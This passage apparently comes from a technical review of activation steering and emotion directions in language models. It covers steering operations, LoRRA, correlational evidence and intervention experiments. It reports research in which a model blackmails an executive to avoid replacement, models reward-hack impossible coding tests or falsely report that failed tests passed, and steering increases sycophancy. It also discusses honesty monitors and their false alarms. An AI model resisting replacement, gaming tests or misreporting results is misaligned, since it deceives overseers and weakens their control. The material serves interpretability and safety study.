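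The best layer depends on the concept. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues' "Love" vector worked best at layer 6 of 48, while a vector for conspiracy theories, a more abstract concept, worked better at layer 23. Zou and colleagues added their emotion vectors at the layers where reading worked well. Choosing layers this way is convenient, but a direction can be good for reading and useless for steering, as it was for utility, so measuring the effect on the output is safer.

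A vector should also normally be added at the layer it was taken from. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. It made the text barely angrier, if at all. The difference taken just before layer 2 had a larger but inconsistent effect: some outputs insulted the reader and others complimented them. They conclude that much of the conversion from the word "anger" to something that makes the output angry happens in the early layers. But activations are shorter in the early layers, so these vectors were probably also weaker, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

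Methods differ in which token positions they add the vector to. Lu and colleagues add theirs at every token. Turner and colleagues add theirs only at the start of the prompt, lining up the first token of the steering vector with the first token of the user's text. Attention then carries the effect to the rest of the text. They found that adding the vector at later positions had a stronger effect, but adding it at the last position reliably broke the syntax. They suggest this happens because attention can't then combine the vector with the rest of the context.

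Steering only some tokens can also help in an experiment. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between two activities, they added an emotion vector only at the tokens that named one of them, so the other activity served as a comparison within the same prompt. Steering every token would have made it hard to tell a change in Claude's attitude to one activity from a change in its general mood.

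### Adding, amplifying and removing

Zou and colleagues distinguish three operations on an activation. The basic one, linear combination, is the addition from the steps above, with a plus sign to strengthen the concept and a minus sign to weaken it:

h' = h ± αv

This makes the same change to every input, which can be a problem. Suppose the direction stands for harmfulness, and the aim is to make a model better at refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector may make a request for a cake recipe look harmful too. Zou and colleagues therefore also use a piece-wise operation, in which the sign of the push depends on the activation:

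h' = h + α sign(h · v) v

The operation adds αv if the dot product is positive and subtracts αv if it is negative. This pushes the model's representation of a request further toward whichever side it was already on, harmful or harmless. In the experiment, this led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than plain addition did, though the difference was at most two percentage points.

The formula uses only the sign of the dot product, so the push is the same size however strongly the concept is represented. A request whose dot product is barely on the harmful side of zero gets as large a push as an obviously harmful one. The alternative h' = h + k(h · v)v would make the push proportional to the dot product, multiplying the component along v by 1 + k.

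The piece-wise formula also assumes that activations with the concept have positive dot products and those without it have negative ones. But in the toy example, the two calm sentences score 1 and 0.33 on anger, so the operation would increase their anger scores. Subtracting a threshold, such as 2, from the dot product first would fix this.

Projection removes the concept by projecting v out of the activation, the same operation that removed neutral components from the emotion vectors:

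h' = h − ((h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

‖v‖ is the length of v, so the denominator is 1 for a unit direction. The angry activation (3, 0, 4) has a dot product of 4.67 with v. Subtracting 4.67v leaves (−0.11, 1.56, 0.89), whose dot product with v is zero. Subtracting a fixed α would leave some anger in one activation and give another a negative dot product with v. Projection avoids both problems, which is why Zou and colleagues use it for termination tests. But a later layer can add the concept back to the residual stream, so projecting at a single layer may not be enough.

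### Keeping an activation within a range

Lu and colleagues use a milder intervention called activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls outside a chosen range. Their direction, the Assistant Axis, is the average activation when the model answers as its usual assistant self minus the average when it plays other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. They want to stop the model from drifting too far towards the other characters, so they set a floor τ on the dot product:

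h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the dot product is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling, which would make more sense for anger. With a ceiling of 1, the toy model's calm activation (1, 1, 1) stays the same because its dot product is already 1. The angry activation (3, 0, 4) becomes (0.56, 1.22, 1.56), which lowers its dot product to 1.

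Anthropic presents capping as a light-touch alternative to constant steering, which risks making the model less capable. How much capping intervenes depends on where the floor is set. Lu and colleagues collected dot products from 912,000 responses, some in the assistant persona and some in character, and tried setting the floor at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harmful answers and preserving capabilities. They note that it is also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. If so, a good share of ordinary responses must fall below the floor and be changed slightly too.

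A floor set using one kind of input may also not suit others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared Qwen 3's default activations in different languages with the floor from English data, and found that the English thresholds do not transfer. If a language's default activation is below the English floor, capping would raise the activation even when the model is behaving normally.

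### Several layers or several concepts

Lu and colleagues had to cap activations in several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With plain addition, the pushes at different layers can accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward. A strength of 0.5 at each of eight neighbouring layers could amount to about 4 by the last one, unless the blocks in between counteract it. Capping avoids this because each layer makes up only the remaining shortfall.

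To steer two concepts at once, the obvious method is to add both vectors:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ to an activation, where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors separated by an angle θ, raises its dot product with v₁ by α₁ + α₂ cos θ. If the directions are at right angles, adding one doesn't change the dot product with the other. If α₁ and α₂ are both 1, the dot product with each direction rises by 1.5 when cos θ is 0.5, but by only 0.5 when cos θ is −0.5.

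Van der Weij and colleagues tried to steer five behaviours at once, including myopia, wealth-seeking and agreeableness. They first merged the five vectors into one by summing or averaging them, with or without weights, and then added or subtracted the result. These eight methods mostly failed. They then added each vector separately at its own layer, from layer 11 for myopia to layer 15 for opposition to immigration.

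The researchers had worried that adding the vectors at separate layers would cause a different problem, because a vector computed for layer 12 is added to activations that the change at layer 11 has already altered. In practice, using separate layers worked better than merging the vectors, but it was reliable for only two of the five behaviours. A single coefficient controlled the strength of all five vectors, so tuning each one separately might work better.

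### A new vector for each input

A fixed steering vector pushes every input in the same direction, even if honesty requires different changes in a medical answer and a joke. Zou and colleagues avoid this with contrast vectors, which they compute separately for each input from a pair of opposite prompts. For honesty, the prompts were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The steered activation is h' = h + αc, where c is the contrast vector and h comes from the input without either prompt.

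Adding the contrast vector can move the activation further than asking the model to be truthful, because a prompt moves it only as far as the model responds to the prompt, whereas the researcher can make α as large as they like. Zou and colleagues report that asking for truthfulness did not improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the contrast vector improved it more than any other method they tried.

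When a researcher applies contrast vectors at several layers, the change at each layer alters what reaches the next, so vectors computed in advance fit the later layers less well. Zou and colleagues therefore work from the earliest layer to the latest, computing each vector with the earlier changes already in place.

This takes over three times as much computation as ordinary generation. The model runs three times, twice under the opposite prompts and once with steering, and recomputing the vectors layer by layer presumably accounts for the rest.

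### Training the change into the weights

Zou and colleagues avoid that extra computation with Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which trains the model to produce the steered activations by itself.

To do this, they attach small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the model's attention weights and keep the original weights frozen. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter adds the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 entries. The adapter can therefore change the weight matrix's output along at most eight independent directions, but it takes few resources to train.

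The training data are ordinary instructions with responses. For each example, Zou and colleagues:

1. run the original model on the example under the two opposite prompts and compute the contrast vector c at each target layer;
2. run the original model on the plain example to get h, and set the target to h_target = h + αc + βv, where v is an optional fixed reading vector with its own multiplier β;
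3. run the model with adapters on the same plain example to get h_adapter;
4. adjust the adapters to reduce the distance between the two:

loss = ‖m(h_adapter − h_target)‖

The mask m is 0 for tokens before the response and 1 for tokens in it, so only the response's activations count toward the loss. The loss sums these distances over all the target layers. The original model computes the targets, so they stay fixed while the adapters train.

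The adapters receive only the plain example, so they have to learn what difference the opposite prompts would have made. If this generalises to new inputs, the changes are tailored to each input, much as with a contrast vector, but without the extra runs. Merging the adapters into the weights after training lets the model run at essentially its original speed. On TruthfulQA, LoRRA did somewhat worse than contrast vectors but better than a fixed reading vector.

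In exchange, LoRRA is less flexible than a steering vector. Users can raise a steering vector's strength from 0.5 to 0.6 between one token and the next, whereas α in LoRRA is part of the training target. Turner and colleagues also argue that leaving the weights alone helps safety research. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, which may invalidate what researchers had learned about individual neurons and circuits. If they understand the original weights and the effect of an added vector, they still understand the steered model. This argument is weaker against LoRRA than against ordinary fine-tuning, because LoRRA's adapters change only the attention weights, but the merged model is still a different network.

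### Access to the model's internals

Every method in this section needs access to activations or weights. An ordinary chatbot interface only takes in and returns text, and Turner and colleagues point out that commercial APIs generally don't let customers read or change activations either. In practice, this limits steering to a model's developers, anyone they give special access, and anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen.

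Activation addition needs no training, so any machine that can run an open-weight model can also steer it. Turner and colleagues found most of their contrast pairs within minutes. This also makes the method easy to misuse. They warn that if safety training only makes a behaviour unlikely, without removing the model's ability to produce it, a steering vector may bring it back.

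## Correlational evidence: whether the directions track the concept

Correlation tests measure a model's activations without changing them. Emotions are well suited to these tests because researchers can compare the directions with ratings of emotion words that psychologists have already collected from many people.

### Emotions the text doesn't name

Researchers test emotion directions on texts that imply an emotion without naming it, because a direction that responded only to the word "angry" would be detecting the word rather than the emotion. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write scenarios for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust without words that would reveal the emotion. They plotted the activations these scenarios produced in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using t-SNE, which draws a flat map of high-dimensional data and is designed to keep close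 neighbours together. From lower to higher layers, the scenarios gradually formed six clusters, one per emotion, and some mixed emotions, such as happiness combined with sadness, had their own clusters.

The maps are suggestive, but t-SNE distorts distances. A cluster can also form because its scenarios share vocabulary, even if the model does not represent their common emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion vectors over a large collection of documents unrelated to the stories used to create the vectors, including chatbot conversations. The passages that scored highest on each vector illustrated the corresponding emotion. This is a useful check for false positives among the highest scores, but it can't show how often a vector misses an emotion or what a middling score means.

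They also wrote twelve messages that each implied an emotion, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve, which may be because Claude was about to respond sympathetically whatever the news was.

Word associations could account for much of this. Barenholtz used averages of fixed word vectors to match up to half of the new stories to the right one of 12 emotions. Directions built only from the vectors for the emotion words still matched 28–33% of the stories correctly, well above chance.

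The same method worked on Reddit comments. A comment with a given emotion scored above one without it 79–82% of the time. Excluding every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered this by only about one percentage point, so most of the signal comes from other words.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from prompts whose words barely change. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and Sofroniew and colleagues varied the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vector scores changed with the dose.

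In a harder version, a user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol feels great, has no pain left and wants more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg, even though the user sounds delighted. The model must have combined the number with the drug to produce this difference.

Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot test these graded scenarios, and considers the scenarios and steering the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself. However, the scenarios rely on a small number of handwritten templates, so they are better evidence that Claude can make such distinctions than that it makes them reliably.

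### How the emotion vectors are arranged

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, meaning how pleasant they are, and their arousal, meaning how activated the person is. Terror, for example, has low valence and high arousal. If a model arranges emotions similarly, the main directions along which its emotion vectors differ should match human ratings of valence and arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by applying PCA to Claude's 171 emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence (r = 0.81) and the second with arousal (r = 0.66). Squaring these values shows that a linear fit explains about 66%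 of the variation in the first case and 44% in the second.

The researchers treat this geometry as a sanity check, because they would expect a simple embedding model run on the stories, or even on the emotion words alone, to produce a similar arrangement. The geometry is therefore good evidence that the vectors carry emotional meaning, but weak evidence that Claude represents emotions in any richer way than word associations do.

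Two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, show a similar arrangement. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied Anthropic's method to them with nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. The first component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 across 31 layers in Apertus and at 0.83 across 40 layers in Gemma. Claude's 0.81 comes from a single standard layer, so the comparison slightly favors the two small models.

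The two models reached these peaks at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the layers and then climbed steeply. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the set of stories, and with one set it had fallen almost to zero by layer 18. The arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed over those layers, so valence was probably still represented, but no longer along the first component. Someone who looked at only one late layer could have concluded that Gemma doesn't represent valence.

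The correlation with arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues tested Apertus and Gemma on stories written by each model. With Gemma's stories, the correlation exceeded 0.4 in both models, but with Apertus's stories it never exceeded 0.21. Since Apertus also showed a higher correlation on Gemma's stories than on its own, the difference seems to come from the texts. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

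Two other groups avoided generated stories by using GoEmotions, a large set of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, proceeded as follows:

1. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment, and averaged each layer's activations over the whole prompt.
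2. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the activations. They treated its accuracy as a distance, so that emotions that are hard to tell apart count as close together.
3. They drew a flat map of the emotions from these distances and rotated and scaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal as well as possible.
4. They compared the fit with that of 2,000 maps whose labels they had shuffled.

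The real map fitted significantly better than the shuffled ones at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma and 17 of 32 in Mistral. But the analysis included only comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, which probably favours the clearest cases. The researchers also tried models from the Qwen and Llama families, but most recognised emotions too poorly to be included. They repeated the whole analysis on the one exception, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and got similar results.

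Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They computed a direction for each emotion as the difference in mean activations between comments expressing that emotion and neutral comments. In Llama, the first principal component of these directions correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. When they fitted weighted combinations of components to the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words, the correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

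A regression with several components and only 27 words to fit tends to produce high correlations, so a test on other words is more informative. Sun and colleagues projected Llama's activations for 44,728 English words onto the two axes and compared the results with human ratings. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, which means the arousal axis accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. They attribute the weak arousal result to the lack of context, since whether "surprise" is mild or overwhelming depends on the situation, while its pleasantness depends more on the word itself.

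The studies agree that valence is easier to find than arousal, but they disagree about the shape the emotions form. Sun and colleagues describe a circle, as in a classic psychological model. Choi and Weber describe a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Many psychologists now prefer the V because both very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings tend to be intense.

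The evidence that the emotions form a circle is weak in at least one model. Sun and colleagues measure circularity by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. They get 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for the smaller Qwen model and 2.76 for the larger one. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the larger Qwen model's emotions may not form a ring.

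Emotions can be hard to identify in single texts even when the average activations show a clear pattern. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) took neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express various emotions, and compared the activations for these sentences with those for eight sets of human-written texts, including tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories. They used versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. The average activation for an emotion in the human texts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for the rewritten sentences, with mean cosines of 0.83 to 0.94. But linear classifiers trained to recognise the emotions in the human texts had an average accuracy of only 39–47%.

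A single tweet's activation also reflects its subject and style, and emotion may account for only a small part of it. Averaging across tweets mostly cancels out the effects of subject and style. Reichman and colleagues also conclude that emotional content is spread across many neurons and layers.

Agreement with human ratings doesn't mean a model's emotions work like a person's. The ratings record how people judge emotion words, not what happens in their brains. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures. If Claude has one consistent direction for each emotion, it differs from the human brain in that respect.

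### Whose emotion, and for how long

In a conversation, a high score for "afraid" could reflect the user's fear or the tone of the reply Claude is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues separated the two using eight messages that Claude would probably answer in a different mood from the user's. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation.

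The researchers compared the scores at the punctuation ending the user's message with those at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before Claude's reply. The two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. They then averaged the scores over the first 20 tokens of each reply. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the scores at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message, so the emotional tone of the reply is largely settled before Claude starts writing it.

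The 0.87 correlation comes from only eight prompts, and some of it may reflect what Claude's replies have in common. For instance, the "loving" score rose at the colon in every conversation. If most of Claude's replies are warm, the score at the colon can predict warmth without predicting how one reply differs from another.

These results suggest that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase and do not store a lasting mood for the user or Claude.

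The scores are local, but they can still reflect earlier context. In another experiment, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party. The description is the same in both versions. In the early layers, the "happy" scores differed most at the words "hard" and "good" and barely at all during the description. In the later layers, some of the difference persisted throughout the description, and it was pronounced at the colon before the reply. The difference there presumably reflects the reply Claude was about to give, which would be congratulatory in one case and more careful in the other.

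Sofroniew and colleagues did not find activity that persists through a conversation and represents how the Assistant character feels. A transformer may not need such activity. At each new token, attention can retrieve information from the activations of earlier tokens, so the model can recompute the character's emotional state whenever it becomes relevant.

If Claude has been failing at a task and then pauses to format a table, its "desperate" score might drop during the formatting and rise again when it returns to the task. A reading from the table alone would mislead anyone monitoring the model's emotions.

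### An emotion or the situation behind it

Frightening stories usually contain danger, and desperate characters usually have few options left. An emotion vector extracted from such stories may therefore represent the situation instead of the emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's method cannot distinguish the two. On this view, the vectors might represent how severe the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, or whether the consequences can be undone.

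The Tylenol result fits both interpretations. An overdose is frightening because it is dangerous, and the user in the harder version expresses no fear. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the "terrified" score in that case as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation. A better test would use texts in which the emotion doesn't match the situation, such as stories about someone who is calm in mortal danger or terrified of a harmless moth.

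Even if a vector represents an emotion, correlation can't establish that the model uses it. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between the two activities in every pair from a list of 64. They used the choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players, and measured how strongly each emotion vector activated when Claude read about the activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

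The correlation does not show that Claude chooses activities because they activate "blissful", since the activity's description could cause both the activation and the choice. For example, "Help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" may activate "hostile" because it describes cruelty, and Claude may separately reject it because it was trained to refuse fraud. To find out whether the vector influences the choice, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the choice changes.

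### Directions that predict but don't steer

Of the utility directions that Zou and colleagues compared, the one from logistic regression predicted utility best but barely steered the output. To test steering, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A direction succeeded on a scenario if a sentiment classifier scored the continuation higher with the direction added than with it subtracted, so a direction with no effect should succeed about half the time.

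A classifier such as logistic regression can use any activity that correlates with the better scenarios, including activity that has no effect on how later layers predict the next word. Ranking the directions by accuracy alone would have put the one least useful for steering first.

Removing the direction found by contrasting prompts did not noticeably change accuracy, presumably because other directions carried the same information. By contrast, the directions from PCA and from k-means, which clusters activations without labels, did well in the correlation, manipulation and termination tests.

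A direction that only predicts a concept's presence may still be good enough for monitoring. However, its accuracy does not show how the model makes decisions, and suppressing the direction may not change the model's behaviour.

### False alarms

Even for monitoring, a direction can respond to things that often accompany the concept rather than to the concept itself. Zou and colleagues built an indicator for immorality in a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model. It correctly responded when the model's output raised the possibility of threatening children with a gun to get money, but it also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the indicator may not reliably track intent.

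Their lie detector had a similar problem. They asked the model to imagine being a student who got a D− and then secretly threw out the teacher's gradebook, and to say what it would tell the teacher. The model answered that it would admit to the D−, though it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better". The detector flagged those words, although the model was explaining why it wouldn't lie. A monitor like this could also flag a model that is writing a crime novel or discussing the ethics of lying.

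False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Zou and colleagues instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, and the honesty direction distinguished the two cases in held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest statements, and that 1% of a model's statements are lies. Out of 10,000 statements, it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 990 of the 9,900 honest statements, so only one flag in twelve would be correct.

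That calculation assumes the detector is as accurate on ordinary text as on the test examples. It may well be less accurate, as with the emotion classifier that Anthropic trained on generated dialogues.

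## Intervention experiments on emotions

Zou and colleagues ran some of the first intervention experiments on emotions in 2023, when they added emotion vectors to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The tone of its replies shifted towards the chosen emotion, and some replies resembled the outbursts, with aggressive emojis, that had made Microsoft's Bing chatbot notorious earlier that year. Adding the happiness vector also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so emotion vectors seemed to affect what a model agrees to do as well as its tone.

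The least surprising effect of steering with an emotion vector is a change of tone, since the vector can directly raise the scores of related words. Claude's "desperate" vector raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", as Sofroniew and colleagues found by applying the model's output weights to it. Steering also works on very small models. Jeong steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons. When Jeong steered an aggressive text towards calm in GPT-2, the smallest model, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. Such small strengths may be enough because Jeong added the vector at every layer, so its effects could accumulate.

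Experiments on a model's choices are more informative, because a choice can change without any emotional words in the text.

### Claude's preferences

Claude's choices among 64 activities correlated with the activation of vectors such as "blissful". To test whether the activation influences the choice, Sofroniew and colleagues changed the activation and had Claude choose again.

The 64 activities came from eight categories, ranging from helpful and engaging to misaligned and unsafe. The researchers asked Claude whether it would prefer activity A or activity B, and checked which letter the model scored higher as its next token. They ran every pair in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons, and converted the results into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1,374, and helping someone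 defraud elderly people scored 583.

For the intervention, they:

1. divided the activities into 32 to steer and 32 to leave alone;
2. added an emotion vector at strength 0.5 in the middle layers, but only at the tokens that named a steered activity;
3. repeated all the comparisons and recomputed the Elo scores;
4. compared each steered activity's new score with its old one.

The experiment steered activities with 35 emotion vectors. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. An increase of 212 points is substantial, since on the usual Elo scale a player who is that far ahead wins about 77% of games. But it is only about a fifth of the gap between the scores for spreadsheets and for being trusted with something important. Adding 212 points to the fraud activity's score would still leave it far below the score for spreadsheets.

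The earlier correlations predicted the effects of steering well. Vectors that were more active on activities Claude preferred tended to raise scores when used for steering, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.85 across the 35 vectors. Correlations don't always predict steering effects, as Zou and colleagues' logistic regression direction for utility showed. The 0.85 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose vectors with both positive and negative correlations, and a wide range tends to produce a higher correlation.

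All 35 vectors had the same strength, so strength can't explain why some raised scores and others lowered them. It's less clear what the vectors changed. The "hostile" vector might make Claude like an activity less, or it might make Claude read the activity as nastier than described. Claude also only had to pick a letter, which is very different from acting on a preference.

### Blackmail under pressure

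Anthropic's best-known steering experiment came closer to testing how a model behaves. Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, while the released model rarely does.

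The "desperate" vector first activated when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It activated again as the model, writing as Alex, reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Its activation returned to normal once Alex went back to ordinary emails.

Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and adding the "calm" vector made it less frequent. Jeong and the Russian news outlet The Insider both report that "desperate" raised the rate from 22% to 72%, and Jeong also reports that "calm" reduced it to zero. Both are secondary accounts of Anthropic's results, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

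Subtracting "calm" produced the most extreme text, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, which the researchers compare to a loss of hesitation. So removing an unpleasant emotion can make the model behave worse.

Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail rate fell because the model had switched to a different harmful action, so the drop isn't evidence that strong anger makes the model safer.

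### Cheating on impossible tasks

In a second experiment, Claude had to complete coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for lists in general. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task.

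The "desperate" vector was low during Claude's first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. As with blackmail, steering with "desperate" increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and steering with "calm" reduced it. The Insider reports that steering with "desperate" raised the cheating rate from 5% to 70%.

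Subtracting "calm" increased cheating about as much as adding "desperate" did, but it also led the model to write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and to celebrate when the tests passed. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes reasoned methodically and showed no emotion while it cheated.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that an emotion vector can influence behaviour without any visible sign in the output. If so, a monitor that only reads the text would miss that influence. But the lack of emotional language is also consistent with the vector partly representing a situation, in this case one where the ordinary approach has failed. Adding that representation to the activations could make a shortcut more likely without involving anything like an emotion.

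### Desperation or a task going badly

A more recent experiment compares these explanations more directly. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for what they call task badness, meaning how badly a task is going. They had models write 1,774 short stories about 50 everyday tasks, from tuning a piano to recovering data from a corrupted backup. The task goes well in some stories and badly in others. None of the stories involves cheating, and the researchers told the models not to use emotional words. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, after removing components that also vary in neutral text.

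They tested it on software bugs from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict each other and the instructions forbid changing them. The honest outcome is to report that the task can't be done. On one such task, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs without steering. The researchers then subtracted various vectors at one layer, all at a strength of 0.25:

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
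|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | no change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The random direction shows that a disturbance of this size doesn't reduce cheating by itself. The nostalgia vector is a more useful comparison, because nostalgia has no obvious connection to debugging, yet subtracting it reduced cheating by 14 percentage points. Subtracting the desperation vector reduced it by 33 points, so perhaps 19 of those points are specific to desperation rather than common to emotion vectors.

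Subtracting the task badness vector reduced cheating more than subtracting the desperation vector. To test whether this was because the situation matters more than the emotion, the researchers split the task badness vector into two perpendicular parts. The mood part was its projection onto the space spanned by 53 emotion vectors, and the task part was the remainder. After they scaled both parts to the same length, subtracting only the mood part lowered the cheating rate to 33%, and subtracting only the task part lowered it to 70%.

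So the emotional part had the larger effect, but it was a blend that included desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. This is evidence against a purely situational explanation, though it isn't decisive, because emotion vectors come from stories too. If those vectors contain information about situations, so does the emotional part.

Steering could also increase cheating. On a second task, the unsteered model cheated in 41% of runs. Adding the task badness direction at a strength of 0.25 raised this to 87%, and adding the desperation direction raised it to 83%. With task badness added, the model recognised the contradiction in the tests just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. With task badness subtracted, in the runs where the model didn't cheat, it kept trying honest fixes until it ran out of submissions. At these strengths, steering seems to have changed how long the model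 persisted rather than whether it understood the problem.

Greater strengths did affect the model's understanding. Subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.5 eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly wrote that the tests had passed just after receiving a message that they had failed. This error may explain the lack of cheating, since there is no reason to cheat on tests that have already passed. The model still succeeded in all 20 runs on a solvable version of the same task, so an ordinary test of competence would not have revealed the problem.

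Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that strengthening calm, or teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, could make them less likely to write code that cheats. That may be true for moderate changes. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report that steering strongly against either task badness or desperation disrupted Qwen's recognition of failure, which would not be much of an improvement on cheating.

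Qwen's results held only partly in two other models. In Gemma-4-31B, adding the task badness direction raised cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it lowered cheating to 20% at the strongest setting. In GPT-OSS-20B, which could get answers from a forbidden function, subtracting the task badness direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise cheating. In a test where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, neither the task badness direction nor the desperation direction had any effect. The instructions in that test were ambiguous, and the model's reasoning did not clearly treat copying as wrong.

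It's hard to say how much cheating these directions cause without steering. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical activation length. The steering vector was 25% of that length, about ten times the natural rise. The researchers infer that natural variation along this direction probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. They also note that steering at a single layer may understate the role of the natural state, which extends over many layers.

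### Valence and arousal as controls

Some researchers steer along the broader dimensions of valence and arousal instead of using one vector per emotion. Sun and colleagues used the valence and arousal axes they had fitted in Llama 3.1 8B to steer the model while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. They steered in 12 directions around the plane of the two axes, at 45 strengths. Automatic classifiers scored the output.

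Steering along the valence axis raised the text's valence by up to 0.75 or lowered it by up to 0.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering along the arousal axis could raise arousal by 0.50 but lower it by only 0.16, and it barely affected valence. Steering valence in either direction raised arousal, which fits the V-shaped arrangement of emotions that Choi and Weber describe.

Arousal steering also affected sycophancy, or agreement with the user's stated opinion. On multiple-choice political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with arousal lowered and 84% with it raised. Two other sets of questions showed the same pattern, but on philosophy questions the range was only 65% to 71%. Steering with nine random directions had little effect on any of these question sets. Arousal steering changed refusals as well, and Sun and colleagues argue that it works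 partly by changing the probabilities of a few characteristic words.

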